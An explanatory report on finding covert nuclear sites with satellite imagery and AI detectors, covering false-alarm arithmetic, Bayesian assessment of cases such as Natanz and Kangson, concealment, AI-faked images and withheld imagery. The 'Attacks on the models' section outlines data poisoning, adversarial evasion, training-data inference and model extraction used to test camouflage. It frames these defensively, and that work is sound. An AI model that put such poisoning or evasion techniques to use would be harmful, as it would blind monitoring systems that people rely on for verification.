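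These figures probably overstate the method's performance a little. The team tried more than 200 combinations and reported the ones that did best on the same 16 bases, so the best combination might do worse elsewhere. But two of the 16 were newer bases that the previous automated search had found, so the method can find sites that were missing from the list.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose a country of one million square kilometers has 10 secret sites, and a detector finds 90 percent of them and raises one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometers. The detector then produces 9 correct hits and 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of the places it flags is a real site. The assumed false alarm rate is reasonable for a distinctive target, since the missile study had one false alarm per 270 square kilometers before its second stage and one per 2,300 after it.

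Finding the tenth site would barely change the precision, but cutting false alarms by 90 percent would raise it to about 8 percent. Once recall is high, developers therefore have good reason to concentrate on reducing false alarms.

A false alarm rate that is acceptable in a small survey can be far too high for searching a large area. *Archaeological Sites Detection with a Human-AI Collaboration Workflow* (2023) describes testing a model on 104 square kilometers of Iraq, where archaeologists had marked 20 likely ancient sites in satellite images. The model found 17 of them and suggested around 20 other shapes, which an expert could quickly dismiss. At the same rate, a search of a million square kilometers would produce about 190,000 false alarms.

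Analysts can shorten the list of flags by checking each one with a second sensor or against the news. The table below uses the following rates, which are invented. The second sensor confirms 90 percent of the real sites. It also confirms 5 percent of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the detector's, or 30 percent if the same buildings tend to cause errors in both. The news filter keeps only flags near a place mentioned in a report of suspicious activity, which leaves 40 percent of the real sites and 1 percent of the false alarms.

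| Method | Real sites kept | False alarms kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| With second sensor, independent errors | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| With second sensor, shared errors | 8.1 | 300 | 2.6% |
| With news filter | 3.6 | 10 | 26% |

Optical and thermal images can mislead for the same reason. The cooling units on a refrigerated warehouse are visible in an optical image and look warm in a thermal one, so the thermal image would wrongly support identifying the building as an enrichment plant. The news filter gives the highest precision but discards more than half of the real sites, so it is better to use news to decide which flags to check first and keep the rest on the list.

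News can also narrow the area to be searched. If a report points to a province of 50,000 square kilometers, the same detector will raise only about 50 false alarms. BlackSky, the satellite company that worked with Sandia, offered a feed that collected news articles by keyword, and Smartt and colleagues proposed using such articles to trigger new images automatically.

Even without any of this, the detector would save money. At the 2015 price of $350 for an archived image, sharp pictures of all 1,009 flagged places would cost about $350,000, compared with $14 million for the whole country. But a sharp picture is enough to confirm or rule out a site only if the target is recognizable. A reviewer needs only a second or two to dismiss a football field that the software flagged as a missile base, but a plain industrial hall with a fence may still be suspect after weeks of work.

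### Why nuclear sites are a hard case

Missile bases are well suited to automated detection because they tend to look alike and there are plenty of examples. Nuclear sites are few, and they vary more because a state can choose between several routes to a weapon. A reactor on a river, a centrifuge hall and a field of uranium wells look almost nothing alike from above, so each would need its own set of examples. Parada and colleagues add that relevant images may be sensitive and that labeling them takes time and expert knowledge.

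The large public collections of labeled satellite images help mainly with sites that are easy to find anyway. Pritt and Chern (2020), in *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning*, used one such collection, Functional Map of the World, to train networks to sort images into 63 classes of objects and facilities. The classes include nuclear power plants, which states rarely try to hide. Sorting these images is also easier than searching a country, because each image is already centered on the object or facility to be classified.

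A more serious problem is that every secret plant in a training set is one that somebody found, so the network is trained only on concealment that failed. It might recognize every previously discovered plant in a test and still miss the next one, because that plant's builders had studied the same discoveries.

### Making up for the missing examples

One remedy is to create artificial examples. In 2023 Sandia released Limbo, a set of real and synthetic images of uranium hexafluoride containers, because so few real safeguards images are public, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Artificial intelligence and its convergence with nuclear safety security and safeguards*. Containers are well suited to synthetic images because engineers know exactly what they look like. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) applied the idea to overhead images for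 a verification exercise. But a synthetic picture of a secret plant can show only what its designer thinks such a plant looks like, so it would not have prepared anyone for an unexpected technology like Iraq's calutrons.

Developers can also start with a network trained on other pictures and retrain it on a few examples of the real target. Cannaday and colleagues started with networks trained on ordinary photographs. xView, a public collection of satellite images, contains about a million labeled objects, including trucks, ships and buildings. A detector trained on these could pick out parts of a nuclear site, but it would also find the same parts at many factories.

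A less ambitious detector might look for any building and leave the analyst to work out its purpose. *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets* describes such a network for nuclear monitoring, which found most of the structures of interest along with some false positives. The network could help the IAEA compare a declared site with the state's map. *Nuclear Verification from Space* (2022) proposed detecting changes in free Sentinel-2 images, which would not require software that can recognize a nuclear plant. But a national search for new buildings would also flag new schools and warehouses.

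General-purpose models trained on both images and text offer another way to deal with the shortage of labeled images. An analyst can describe a target in words or show the model a few pictures instead of assembling a large training set. According to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), experts at an IAEA workshop thought this could give useful results with minimal labeled data, but noted that smaller, specialized models sometimes perform better. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explored how to adapt general-purpose models to satellite images with very few examples.

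Language models can also direct other programs. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) describes a Chinese system in which a user might ask for an analysis of a port. A language model divides the request into tasks such as detecting ships, classifying them and predicting traffic, and software agents carry them out with specialized tools. This could save an analyst many routine steps, but it does not solve the problem of examples, because the analyst still needs to know what a hidden plant looks like to describe it to a language model.

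### What laboratories and the IAEA use

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*, the IAEA's Rafael Grossi says that AI already helps to analyze satellite images, among other things, in safeguards, but that "AI still needs a human to make sure it is right". The agency's other documents suggest that this work is at an early stage. The workshop report of January 2025 says that AI was already bringing gains in sorting open-source information and reviewing footage from surveillance cameras. For satellite images, it recommends that the agency develop its own benchmarks to test models under safeguards conditions. In early 2026 the IAEA advertised an internship to build prototype machine-learning tools for its imagery analysts (*Internship*, 2026).

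None of this is evidence that the agency searches whole countries automatically, though it may well have tools that it does not publicize. The workshop report also says that AI cannot replace inspectors and analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions.

American laboratories describe more varied uses. Sandia's team had too much data for people to label by hand, so it trained a network to label vehicles at the industrial site it was watching. Jingjie He writes in *The emerging AI battlespace* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) that Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses AI to remove haze from images, count objects and classify what a facility does.

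The article also gives an example much closer to a search for secret plants. In 2021 the intelligence company Janes, working with Stanford University and two satellite data companies, used machine learning to help identify a possible centrifuge assembly plant under construction in Iran. The identification relied on people as well as software, and it did not establish what the building was for.

Counting military equipment at known bases is easier, and companies already do it publicly. From February 2026, the Shanghai company MizarVision published satellite images of American forces in the Middle East with AI-generated labels identifying aircraft by type, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*. Aircraft come in a limited number of types, and software can learn to recognize them from thousands of pictures. Success at identifying aircraft is therefore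 weak evidence that the same software could find a disguised enrichment plant.

### Attacks on the models

A state that knows others are searching with AI can try to fool the software. Jingjie He describes four kinds of attack.

Data poisoning means tampering with the training images or their labels so that the model learns something false. For example, an attacker might teach it to treat buildings with a certain roof marking as harmless. The shortage of nuclear examples makes this more worrying, because developers have to use images from whatever sources they can find.

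Model evasion changes the input to a model without changing the model itself. Small alterations to an image, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can push a target's score below the threshold. Patterns painted on real objects might do the same, although Jingjie He notes that how well this works against satellites still needs research. The patterns could also create decoys. If decoys raised the false alarms in the example above from 1,000 to 5,000, the detector would still find 9 of the 10 sites, but reviewers would have about five times as many flags to check.

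In data inference, an attacker uses a model to work out what was in its training data. If the model detects nuclear sites, this could reveal which secret sites the analysts already know about. In model extraction, an attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses the answers to train a copy. The attacker could then test camouflage on the copy until something worked, without alerting anyone.

The article recommends controlling access to data and models, checking their quality, making the models more robust, monitoring them in use, sharing warnings between organizations, and planning for failures. Using several kinds of sensor should also help, since a painted pattern that fools an optical detector doesn't hide a building's heat. Regular tests on known sites could reveal that someone has damaged a model, but they would probably miss a model that an attacker had trained to ignore one marking,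 unless a test site had that marking.

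## How much the evidence proves: confirmed and mistaken findings

When software or a person flags a building, someone has to decide how far to believe the suspicion. Probability theory has a rule for this, called Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a suspicion is true before a new observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 99 correspond to a probability of 1 percent. The likelihood ratio is the probability of making the observation if the suspicion is true, divided by the probability of making it if the suspicion is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the observation is not evidence for or against the suspicion, even if it looks suspicious.

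### A suspicious building

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a large industrial hall is a secret enrichment plant. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Observation | If an enrichment plant | If an ordinary factory | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling units outside | 90% | 30% | 3 | 2.9% |
| High wall around the site | 80% | 20% | 4 | 11% |
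| Enriched uranium on an inspector's swipe | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 99% |

The two features in the satellite image multiply the odds by 12, but the building is still probably a factory. The swipe result is nearly conclusive because an ordinary factory would almost never produce it.

How much a wall proves depends on what else the building might be. If most other halls in the region are arms factories, perhaps 80 percent of those have walls too. The ratio for the wall is then 1 instead of 4, and the probability stays at 2.9 percent. Missing features are also evidence. If the analyst sees no cooling units, the ratio is 10 percent divided by 70 percent, which cuts the odds to a seventh.

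Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the observations are independent among buildings with the same purpose. If factories with walls are more likely than other factories to have cooling units, the second observation adds less evidence than the table suggests.

### When a report tells the analyst where to look

Suppose a newspaper reports a secret enrichment plant in a town with 20 large halls. An analyst buys a satellite image, finds a hall with cooling units and a wall around it, and announces that the imagery has confirmed the report.

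Finding a hall with both features is only weak evidence that the report is true. According to the table, 6 percent of ordinary factories have both. The chance that at least one of the 20 halls has both is 71 percent (1 − 0.94²⁰) if the report is false and 91 percent if it is true, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.3. The ratio would have been 12 if the newspaper had named the hall in advance, because the analyst could not then have picked the best match.

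The news report may also change how the analyst reads the image, because people interpret a plain shed differently when they expect it to contain centrifuges. One check is to mix the image with pictures of similar halls elsewhere and show them all to a colleague who has not seen the report. If the analyst consults the same officials who briefed the newspaper, the result is circular reporting, because the image analysis and the news report then rely on the same source.

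### Natanz, 2002

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak (*Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime*, 2002). The Institute for Science and International Security then bought satellite images of both places, and *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2002) linked the sites to enriched uranium and heavy water. The opposition group had described Natanz as a fuel production plant. According to Lewis (2007), Hinderstein was the first to identify it publicly as a centrifuge plant.

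Iran tried to hide the purpose of the Natanz plant. Pabian describes buried utility lines, an electrical substation built to look like a workshop, a vehicle entrance under a fake warehouse, and a reported cover story about fighting the spread of deserts. But the underground halls required enormous excavations. President Khatami acknowledged the enrichment plant on February 9, 2003, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. IAEA inspectors went there later that month. By March the agency had described the centrifuges as sophisticated, according to *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003).

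The finding was correct, but the public evidence for it was less independent than it seemed. The institute bought the images because of the tip. According to the Arms Control Association, its conclusions about Arak rested on the images, but those about Natanz also drew on unnamed "other sources". Lewis cites reporting by the journalist Mark Hibbs that American intelligence had suspected Natanz for about a year and had given the IAEA the site's coordinates before the opposition group spoke. *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), by Lewis on Arms Control Wonk, argues that someone had leaked this intelligence to the group.

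If that is right, the tip and the institute's other sources may both have drawn on the same American file. Iran's admission and the inspectors' visit did not depend on that file. But neither showed whether Iran wanted the uranium for power stations or for weapons, and governments kept disputing that for years.

### Al Kibar, 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large square building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. No public analyst had identified it as a reactor. It had no cooling towers, obvious power lines or heavy security. Pabian writes that Syria built much of the reactor below ground level, buried the utilities, and gave the building a false exterior that resembled the Byzantine forts along that stretch of the river.

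American intelligence officials said in April 2008 that their own analysts had found the building by searching images of the region, after hearing of a joint Syrian and North Korean project there. The analysts could not work out its purpose from the outside. They identified it as a reactor from photographs taken inside, which showed a reactor vessel much like the one at Yongbyon. The likelihood ratio was close to 1 for the exterior images and extremely high for the interior photographs.

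Syria said the building was a non-nuclear military site. It cleared the ruins and built a new one in its place. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found uranium particles that did not match Syria's declared material. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

Commercial and free images became useful once people knew where to look. Researchers used coarse archived images to date the start of construction to about late July 2001. Evidence of a new building had therefore been available for six years, but nothing in it would have led an outsider to single out this building from thousands of others.

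### Iraq, February 2003

On February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council satellite images of an ammunition depot at Taji, near Baghdad. He said four of its bunkers held chemical weapons. As evidence, he pointed to a security building and a truck he called a decontamination vehicle. The truck was missing from a later image, and Powell said Iraq had cleaned up the site before UN inspectors arrived.

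The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that the State Department's own intelligence analysts had objected before the speech. They pointed out that the vehicle could be a water truck, which crews commonly keep nearby for fire safety when they move conventional explosives. On February 14, 2003, Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Council that the activity could just as easily have been routine.

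If such a truck is present during 90 percent of chemical weapons work and 60 percent of conventional work, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Someone who was 80 percent sure about the bunkers would become 86 percent sure after seeing the image. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived inspectors in the 1990s, so many officials started out nearly certain, and the images seemed to confirm what they already believed.

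After the invasion, American search teams found no chemical weapons stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed them in 1991. In 2005, a presidential commission found that analysts had also mistaken extra sightings of trucks for extra activity. American satellites had begun photographing suspected sites more often in 2002, and twice as many images of an unchanged depot will show roughly twice as many trucks.

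### The tunnels and the 3,000 warheads

In November 2011 the Washington Post reported on a study by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, and his students at Georgetown University. They had spent three years collecting Chinese military journals, news reports, videos and satellite images about the tunnels of China's missile force. Chinese media had put the tunnels' length at about 5,000 km. The study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, while most outside estimates were in the low hundreds.

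The tunnels were real, and the students had gathered a lot of material about them. But a country would have reasons to dig whether it had 3,000 warheads or 200. The smaller force arguably needs tunnels more, because an enemy could hope to destroy all of it in one attack. The length of the tunnels is therefore very weak evidence of the number of warheads. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced high warhead figures used in the study to unsourced internet posts from the 1990s.

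Plutonium supply provides a better test of the claim that China had 3,000 warheads. Independent estimates at the time gave China about 1.8 tons of weapons plutonium, enough for about 450 warheads at 4 kg each. Building 3,000 would take 12 tons. No inspector has ever counted China's warheads, so the dispute ended with better estimates rather than proof. In 2020 the US Defense Department put the stockpile in the low 200s.

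### Kangson

The longest of these disputes is over whether a walled site near Pyongyang is a uranium enrichment plant, as The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) claimed. Jeffrey Lewis's team at the Middlebury Institute had found the site after news reports revealed that American intelligence called a secret enrichment plant Kangson, an old name for the town of Chollima. The team searched the area and eliminated other facilities, which gave it many chances to find a coincidental match. An American official then confirmed that this was the site intelligence meant. That settled the location but was not separate evidence of what the building contained.

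Lewis was less certain than the article's title implied, telling The Diplomat that "we can't say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant". Within weeks, 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) argued that the location in particular suggested some other purpose. In 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020), Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, proposed that the site was probably a workshop for making centrifuge parts.

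| Observation | As an enrichment plant | As a workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Wall around the site | Expected | Similar to security at North Korean arms factories |
| No snow on the main roof in winter | Centrifuges and their equipment give off heat | So do heated workshops |
| Monuments | May mark a leader's secret visit | Common at industrial sites |
| Windows suggesting an upper floor | Odd, since centrifuges need heavy, steady mounts | Normal |
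| No air conditioning units visible | Hard to explain | Less surprising |
| No uranium cylinders seen | 40 to 60 transfers a year expected | Expected |

The first three observations had impressed the 2018 team, but they fit a workshop almost as well as an enrichment plant, and the last three fit a workshop better. On the images alone, Heinonen's reading was at least as good as the original one. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (August 2024) still said only that Kangson "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the enrichment plant at Yongbyon, and that the agency could not confirm the purpose of any such site without access.

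North Korea added an annex to the main building between February and early April 2024. On September 13, its state media published five photographs of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges but didn't name the site. NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) reported that the outline of one modern-looking room lined up well with the new construction. In The Star's *Kim’s secret nuclear factory* (2024), Lewis called the annex's odd shape and its unusual columns and beams a "strong match".

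Not everyone agreed with Lewis's team. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) said the larger room might be at Yongbyon and left the location of the other open. The larger room was weak evidence of location because the main halls at the two sites have similar dimensions. The annex was more useful, because few buildings share its outline and Lewis's team had no influence over what North Korea chose to photograph. Heinonen still doubted the match, according to Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site*, partly because he saw no sense in putting centrifuges under offices.

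In March 2025, however, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that the photographs showed an undeclared enrichment facility at Kangson, The Korea Herald reported. Heinonen's objection about floors has also weakened, since the new plant at Yongbyon has cascades on both of its floors. That building is different and much newer, but it shows that North Korean engineers are willing to put centrifuges on an upper floor. In August 2026 the IAEA also saw signs that enrichment had begun in the Kangson annex in January, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

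Kangson is now very probably an enrichment plant, though no inspector has been inside.

The photographs also narrowed estimates of output. VERTIC had previously calculated that North Korea could have made between 280 kg and 2.1 tons of highly enriched uranium by the end of 2023. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*, which uses the photographs, gives a range of 1.8 to 2.6 tons for the end of 2025. The upper figure was previously more than seven times the lower one and is now less than one and a half times as large.

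One of the 2018 claims now looks wrong. An American intelligence source had told The Diplomat that Kangson produced twice as much as Yongbyon. Lair and Lewis (2025), in *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK*, estimate from the photographs that Kangson's original hall could produce 73 kg a year and that the two halls Yongbyon had in 2018 could together produce 86 kg.

### What made the difference

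Some mistakes take only a few days to correct because the site is open to visitors. In 2015 the opposition group that had been right about Natanz announced an underground enrichment plant in Tehran. According to Pabian, Lewis found a GPS track that a European technician had left on an online map after visiting the site, and emailed the technician. The site was most likely a center for making security badges. A blogger then showed that the group's photograph of the supposed underground plant came from an above-ground picture in a company brochure.

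Analysts also suspected a Syrian cotton mill of housing centrifuges, which proved mistaken after a German journalist interviewed the engineer who had built it. Pabian shows a circular concrete foundation near Shiraz in Iran that closely resembled the early stages of Iran's reactor at Arak. Suspecting a reactor would have been reasonable, since Iran had told the IAEA that it planned a research reactor at Shiraz, but ground photographs online showed that the building was a 30-story hotel.

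Evidence from the ground or from inside did the most to settle these cases, as it did at Natanz and Al Kibar. This is the main thing satellite analysts lack, and they can only partly make up for it. They can look for features that the most likely innocent explanation would not produce, such as the outline of the Kangson annex, rather than ones it could, such as a truck beside a bunker. They can also trace each source back to its origin, which would have shown early on how weak the Chinese warhead figures were.

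Analysts can also publish the best rival explanation alongside their own. Heinonen was probably wrong that Kangson was a workshop, but because he proposed it, other analysts knew to look next for floors, air conditioning and cylinders. Powell did not mention that the truck in his images could be a water truck, so the Council had no rival explanation to test his claim against until Blix replied.

### When nothing turns up

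Searches that find nothing follow the same rule. If d is the detection probability and f the false alarm rate, then:

odds of a violation after a clean search = odds before × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a secret plant, and the false-alarm rate f is 5 percent. A search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 1.2 percent if the detection rate d is 90 percent, but only to 7.6 percent if d is 30 percent.

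For undeclared sites, d may be far lower than that. Pabian and colleagues explain that a reliable estimate would require knowing how strong the possible indicators are, how well the available tools detect them, and what share of the country analysts can cover. Suppose analysts have examined 20 percent of the country, a plant has a 50 percent chance of showing any outward sign, and analysts would recognize that sign 60 percent of the time. Then d is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6 percent, and a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that a plant exists from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. Before September 2007, the lack of any public report of a reactor in Syria was about equally weak evidence that there wasn't one.

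The same reasoning applies to the absence of visible cylinders at Kangson. Suppose the plant made 50 transfers a year, each of which left a cylinder outdoors for an hour. Weekly images taken at random times would have a 74 percent chance of showing no cylinder all year, and daily images a 12 percent chance. Seeing none is therefore weak evidence against transfers for a research group that buys a few images, but fairly strong evidence for a government that watches constantly. Heinonen relied on government monitoring, citing a UN panel whose member states had noticed no transfers. But The Diplomat had described what looked like an opening in the main hall large enough for trucks. If crews loaded the cylinders indoors, even constant watching would not have shown them.

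The IAEA faces this problem whenever it reports "no indication" of undeclared activity. Pabian and colleagues point out that the agency is then inferring that further checks would find nothing, because its existing checks found nothing and it considers them sufficient. It drew that conclusion for 70 states in 2017. Those states' Additional Protocols let inspectors follow up questions on the ground, which raises the probability of detection, d, well above what images and news could achieve alone, though nobody has published a figure for how much.

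## Concealment, faked images and withheld imagery

Detection probability also depends on how governments respond to being watched. A state can hide what it is doing, and the government that licenses a satellite company can persuade the company to hold back its images. Forged images can instead make analysts believe in a building that doesn't exist or an attack that never happened.

### Hiding from satellites

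Every way of hiding a site costs the state something, and most leave signs of their own.

| Method | Cost to the state | What can still reveal the site |
|---|---|---|
| Burying it | Slow, expensive digging; hard to expand later | Images of the excavation and waste rock; radar measurements of sinking ground |
| Covering it | Little money, but the cover is visible and may breach a treaty | Earlier images, heat, traffic |
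| Making it look ordinary | An awkward layout and light security | Purchases, informants, photographs from the ground |
| Building decoys | Cheap to build, expensive to keep convincing | Repeated images showing no tracks, deliveries or heat |
| Working between satellite passes | Slower work; impossible for a reactor, which runs for months | Radar, satellites that pass at irregular hours, disturbed ground |

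Burying a plant hides its purpose better than its existence. Digging an underground hall 100 m long, 25 m wide and 10 m high produces 25,000 cubic meters of rock, which expands by about half when broken and fills about 2,500 trucks at 15 cubic meters a load. Analysts who have images from the construction period are unlikely to miss this, but they may never learn what the hall is for. A state that intends nothing illegal may still bury a plant to protect it from bombs.

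Covering a site is cheap, and the purpose of a cover can be unclear from above. A Planet image from February 1, 2026, reproduced in Al Jazeera's *US satellite firm Planet Labs announces blackout on war on Iran images*, shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Iran's Isfahan nuclear site. The roof could be meant to keep out the rain or to hide what crews were recovering from the ruins. Because the roof is visible, analysts at least know that they need another source for anything that happened under it afterwards.

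India's nuclear tests of May 1998 are the best-known case of hiding test preparations from satellites. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations at the Pokhran test site, and diplomats used the evidence to press India to stop. Before the 1998 tests, Indian crews worked mostly at night and put equipment back in its usual place by morning. American intelligence gave no warning of the tests, and the 1995 disclosure had probably helped India learn what to hide.

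The same approach would be harder today. A crew that has to stop for an hour around each satellite pass loses one hour a day with one pass and 15 hours with 15. Radar satellites might also record the vehicle tracks.

### Faked images

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the Chinese company MizarVision posted a color image of a ship burning at an Iranian naval base. The American satellite company Vantor recognized the image as its own, taken by a satellite that records only in black and white. Vantor concluded that MizarVision had used AI to add the color, according to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*

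The Tehran Times, an Iranian daily, posted a picture that appeared to show a destroyed American radar base in Qatar. The Central European Media Digital Observatory found that it was an AI-altered Google Earth image of an American base in Bahrain. News reports of a militant attack on the airport at Niamey, in Niger, used an image with AI-generated smoke and fires. Vantor had photographed the airport the same day, and a comparison showed that the image in the reports was of a different airport.

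At the end of July 2026, Google briefly made fake satellite images much easier to produce by adding an AI image generator to Google Earth. Users created plausible scenes of attacks, disasters and sensitive infrastructure, and Google withdrew the feature within a day, according to Geoawesome's *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a “Real or Fake” Label* (2026). Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* that the feature had alarmed journalists and analysts. One AI-generated picture published with the story shows several fires on and near Kharg Island in the Persian Gulf. Other image generators can still produce similar pictures.

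For treaty monitoring, the more worrying fake is a real image with one small change, such as an added building or a missing truck. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set for this problem, built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The set contains 30 real images and 30 altered ones, with masks marking the pixels that changed. Ten of the altered images contain a square pasted from another image, ten contain a pasted object or patch of land, such as a building or a helipad, and ten contain something added with a generative model. The smallest squares are 16 pixels wide, which is about 5 m in an image with 31 cm pixels. The researchers matched the scale of the pasted material to its surroundings, because an error such as an airplane too big for its runway would reveal the fake. They did not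 test any detection software on the set.

In November, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, published a larger set of 18,410 images in *GDD*. They trained five detectors to distinguish real images from wholly synthetic ones. The best accuracy was 99 percent when the test images came from familiar sources and generators. It fell to 89 percent for fakes from unfamiliar generators, and to 82 percent when the real images also came from unfamiliar sources.

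The 82 percent figure is the most relevant to treaty monitoring, because a forger can choose a generator that the detector was not trained on. In that test, the most accurate detector caught 72 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7 percent of the real images. If one image in 100 is fake, the detector would flag about 7 fakes and 69 real images in every 1,000, so a flagged image needs further checks before it is rejected.

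Finding the altered part of an image is harder still. One program trained on the new set located edits with an F1 score of 0.795 (F1 combines precision and recall), but only on the kinds of images and edits it had trained on. When trained on an older collection instead, it scored 0.951 on that collection and 0.266 on the new one. Objects copied from elsewhere in the same image were among the hardest edits to locate.

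### Checking whether an image is genuine

The most reliable checks compare the picture with outside evidence. If it supposedly comes from a commercial satellite, an analyst can look for the original in the company's catalog, buy it and compare the two. Published orbital data also show whether the satellite could have seen the place at the stated time. If a government satellite took the image or the company is withholding it, the analyst can't buy the original and needs an image from another satellite, as in the Niamey case.

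Shadows provide an easier test, because the date, time and place of an image determine the position of the sun. In an image taken with the sun 40 degrees above the horizon, a 50 m stack should have a 60 m shadow, but one pasted from an image with the sun at 60 degrees would have a 29 m shadow, which might also point the wrong way. The test doesn't detect an object copied from within the same image, because its shadow is already correct, and a careful forger can redraw shadows that don't match.

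Image files usually include metadata, such as the sensor, time and coordinates. Inconsistent metadata can expose a careless fake, but anyone can edit metadata, and sharing a picture online often removes it.

Signed provenance is meant to show whether an image has been altered. The imagery company's software calculates a short code from the image file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone has changed even one pixel, the check fails. Ideally, the satellite signs the data before sending them down, because someone could alter the image at the ground station or during the several processing steps. Legitimate processing also changes the pixels, so each step has to sign its own output.

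A valid digital signature shows who issued an image file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the issuer was honest or the building pictured was a decoy. A missing signature is little evidence that an image is fake, because most genuine images have none and taking a screenshot removes it. Signatures would still help to defend genuine images, since a government embarrassed by a real picture can otherwise dismiss it as AI-generated.

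### Orders and requests

American satellite companies have needed a federal license since 1992. The license includes a provision called shutter control, which lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the government has never formally used this power. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution.

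Under a 2020 update to the rules, a restriction imposed by order must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". The order also identifies who is responsible for the decision. A request has no such limits, and because the company complies voluntarily, there may be no official decision to challenge.

Companies have strong commercial reasons to agree to such requests, however. Ollie Ballinger, an open-source researcher, says in a *New York Times* opinion video that the American government is their biggest customer, so any pressure from it "carries a lot of weight" (Ballinger and Toombs (2026), in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*). A company can legally refuse but may worry about its next contract. A request can therefore achieve as much as an order without being subject to the rules that restrict orders.

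### The restrictions of 2026

The clearest example is Planet, whose images of the Middle East had been important to journalists in the first days of the war.

| Date in 2026 | Planet's policy |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Four-day delay for new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| About March 10 | Delay extended to 14 days and widened to all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| April 4 | Images withheld indefinitely, backdated to March 9 |
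| By July 5 | Access at least partly restored |

The first three entries rest on Planet's notices to customers. For the second, Bryan-Low and Roulette reported for Reuters that the company told customers on March 9, while Columbia Journalism Review gives March 11. For the third, Shakil (2026), also for Reuters, reported that Planet was acting on a request from the American government to all satellite imagery providers. Planet's email, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, said the government had asked providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold". Planet made exceptions for urgent needs and for images whose release was in the public interest.

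Vantor also restricted its images, but said it was following its own long-standing policy and had received no explicit request from the US government. That is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the government had asked every provider. Vantor may not have needed a request if it was already withholding the images.

In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored access. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) includes a Planet image of a Saudi airport taken on September 18, so some recent images were available by September.

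Reports of restrictions returned in November, but they are not good evidence of a second cutoff. Abdel-Ghani's article and Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) both rely on Ballinger and Toombs, who covered the restrictions over the whole year and, according to Militarnyi, wrote that Planet had partially restored access. On December 2, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* ("Commercial satellite companies are restricting imaging of the Middle East", 2026) repeated one of the same points. A system that counts articles could easily count these as several independent reports of a new blackout.

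### Counting the damage anyway

Iranian state-affiliated media published high-resolution satellite images throughout the war, claiming that they showed damage to American bases. The Washington Post used these images to measure damage that American companies' images no longer showed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the Post's investigation, *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), explains the method.

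The reporters first confirmed the locations shown in 128 Iranian images. They then looked for the same damage in free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites and, where available, in Planet's images. They verified 109 of the Iranian images and excluded the other 19 because the comparison was inconclusive. They found no sign that Iran had manipulated any of the images. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 military sites, including ten structures that they found in Planet's images but not in the Iranian ones.

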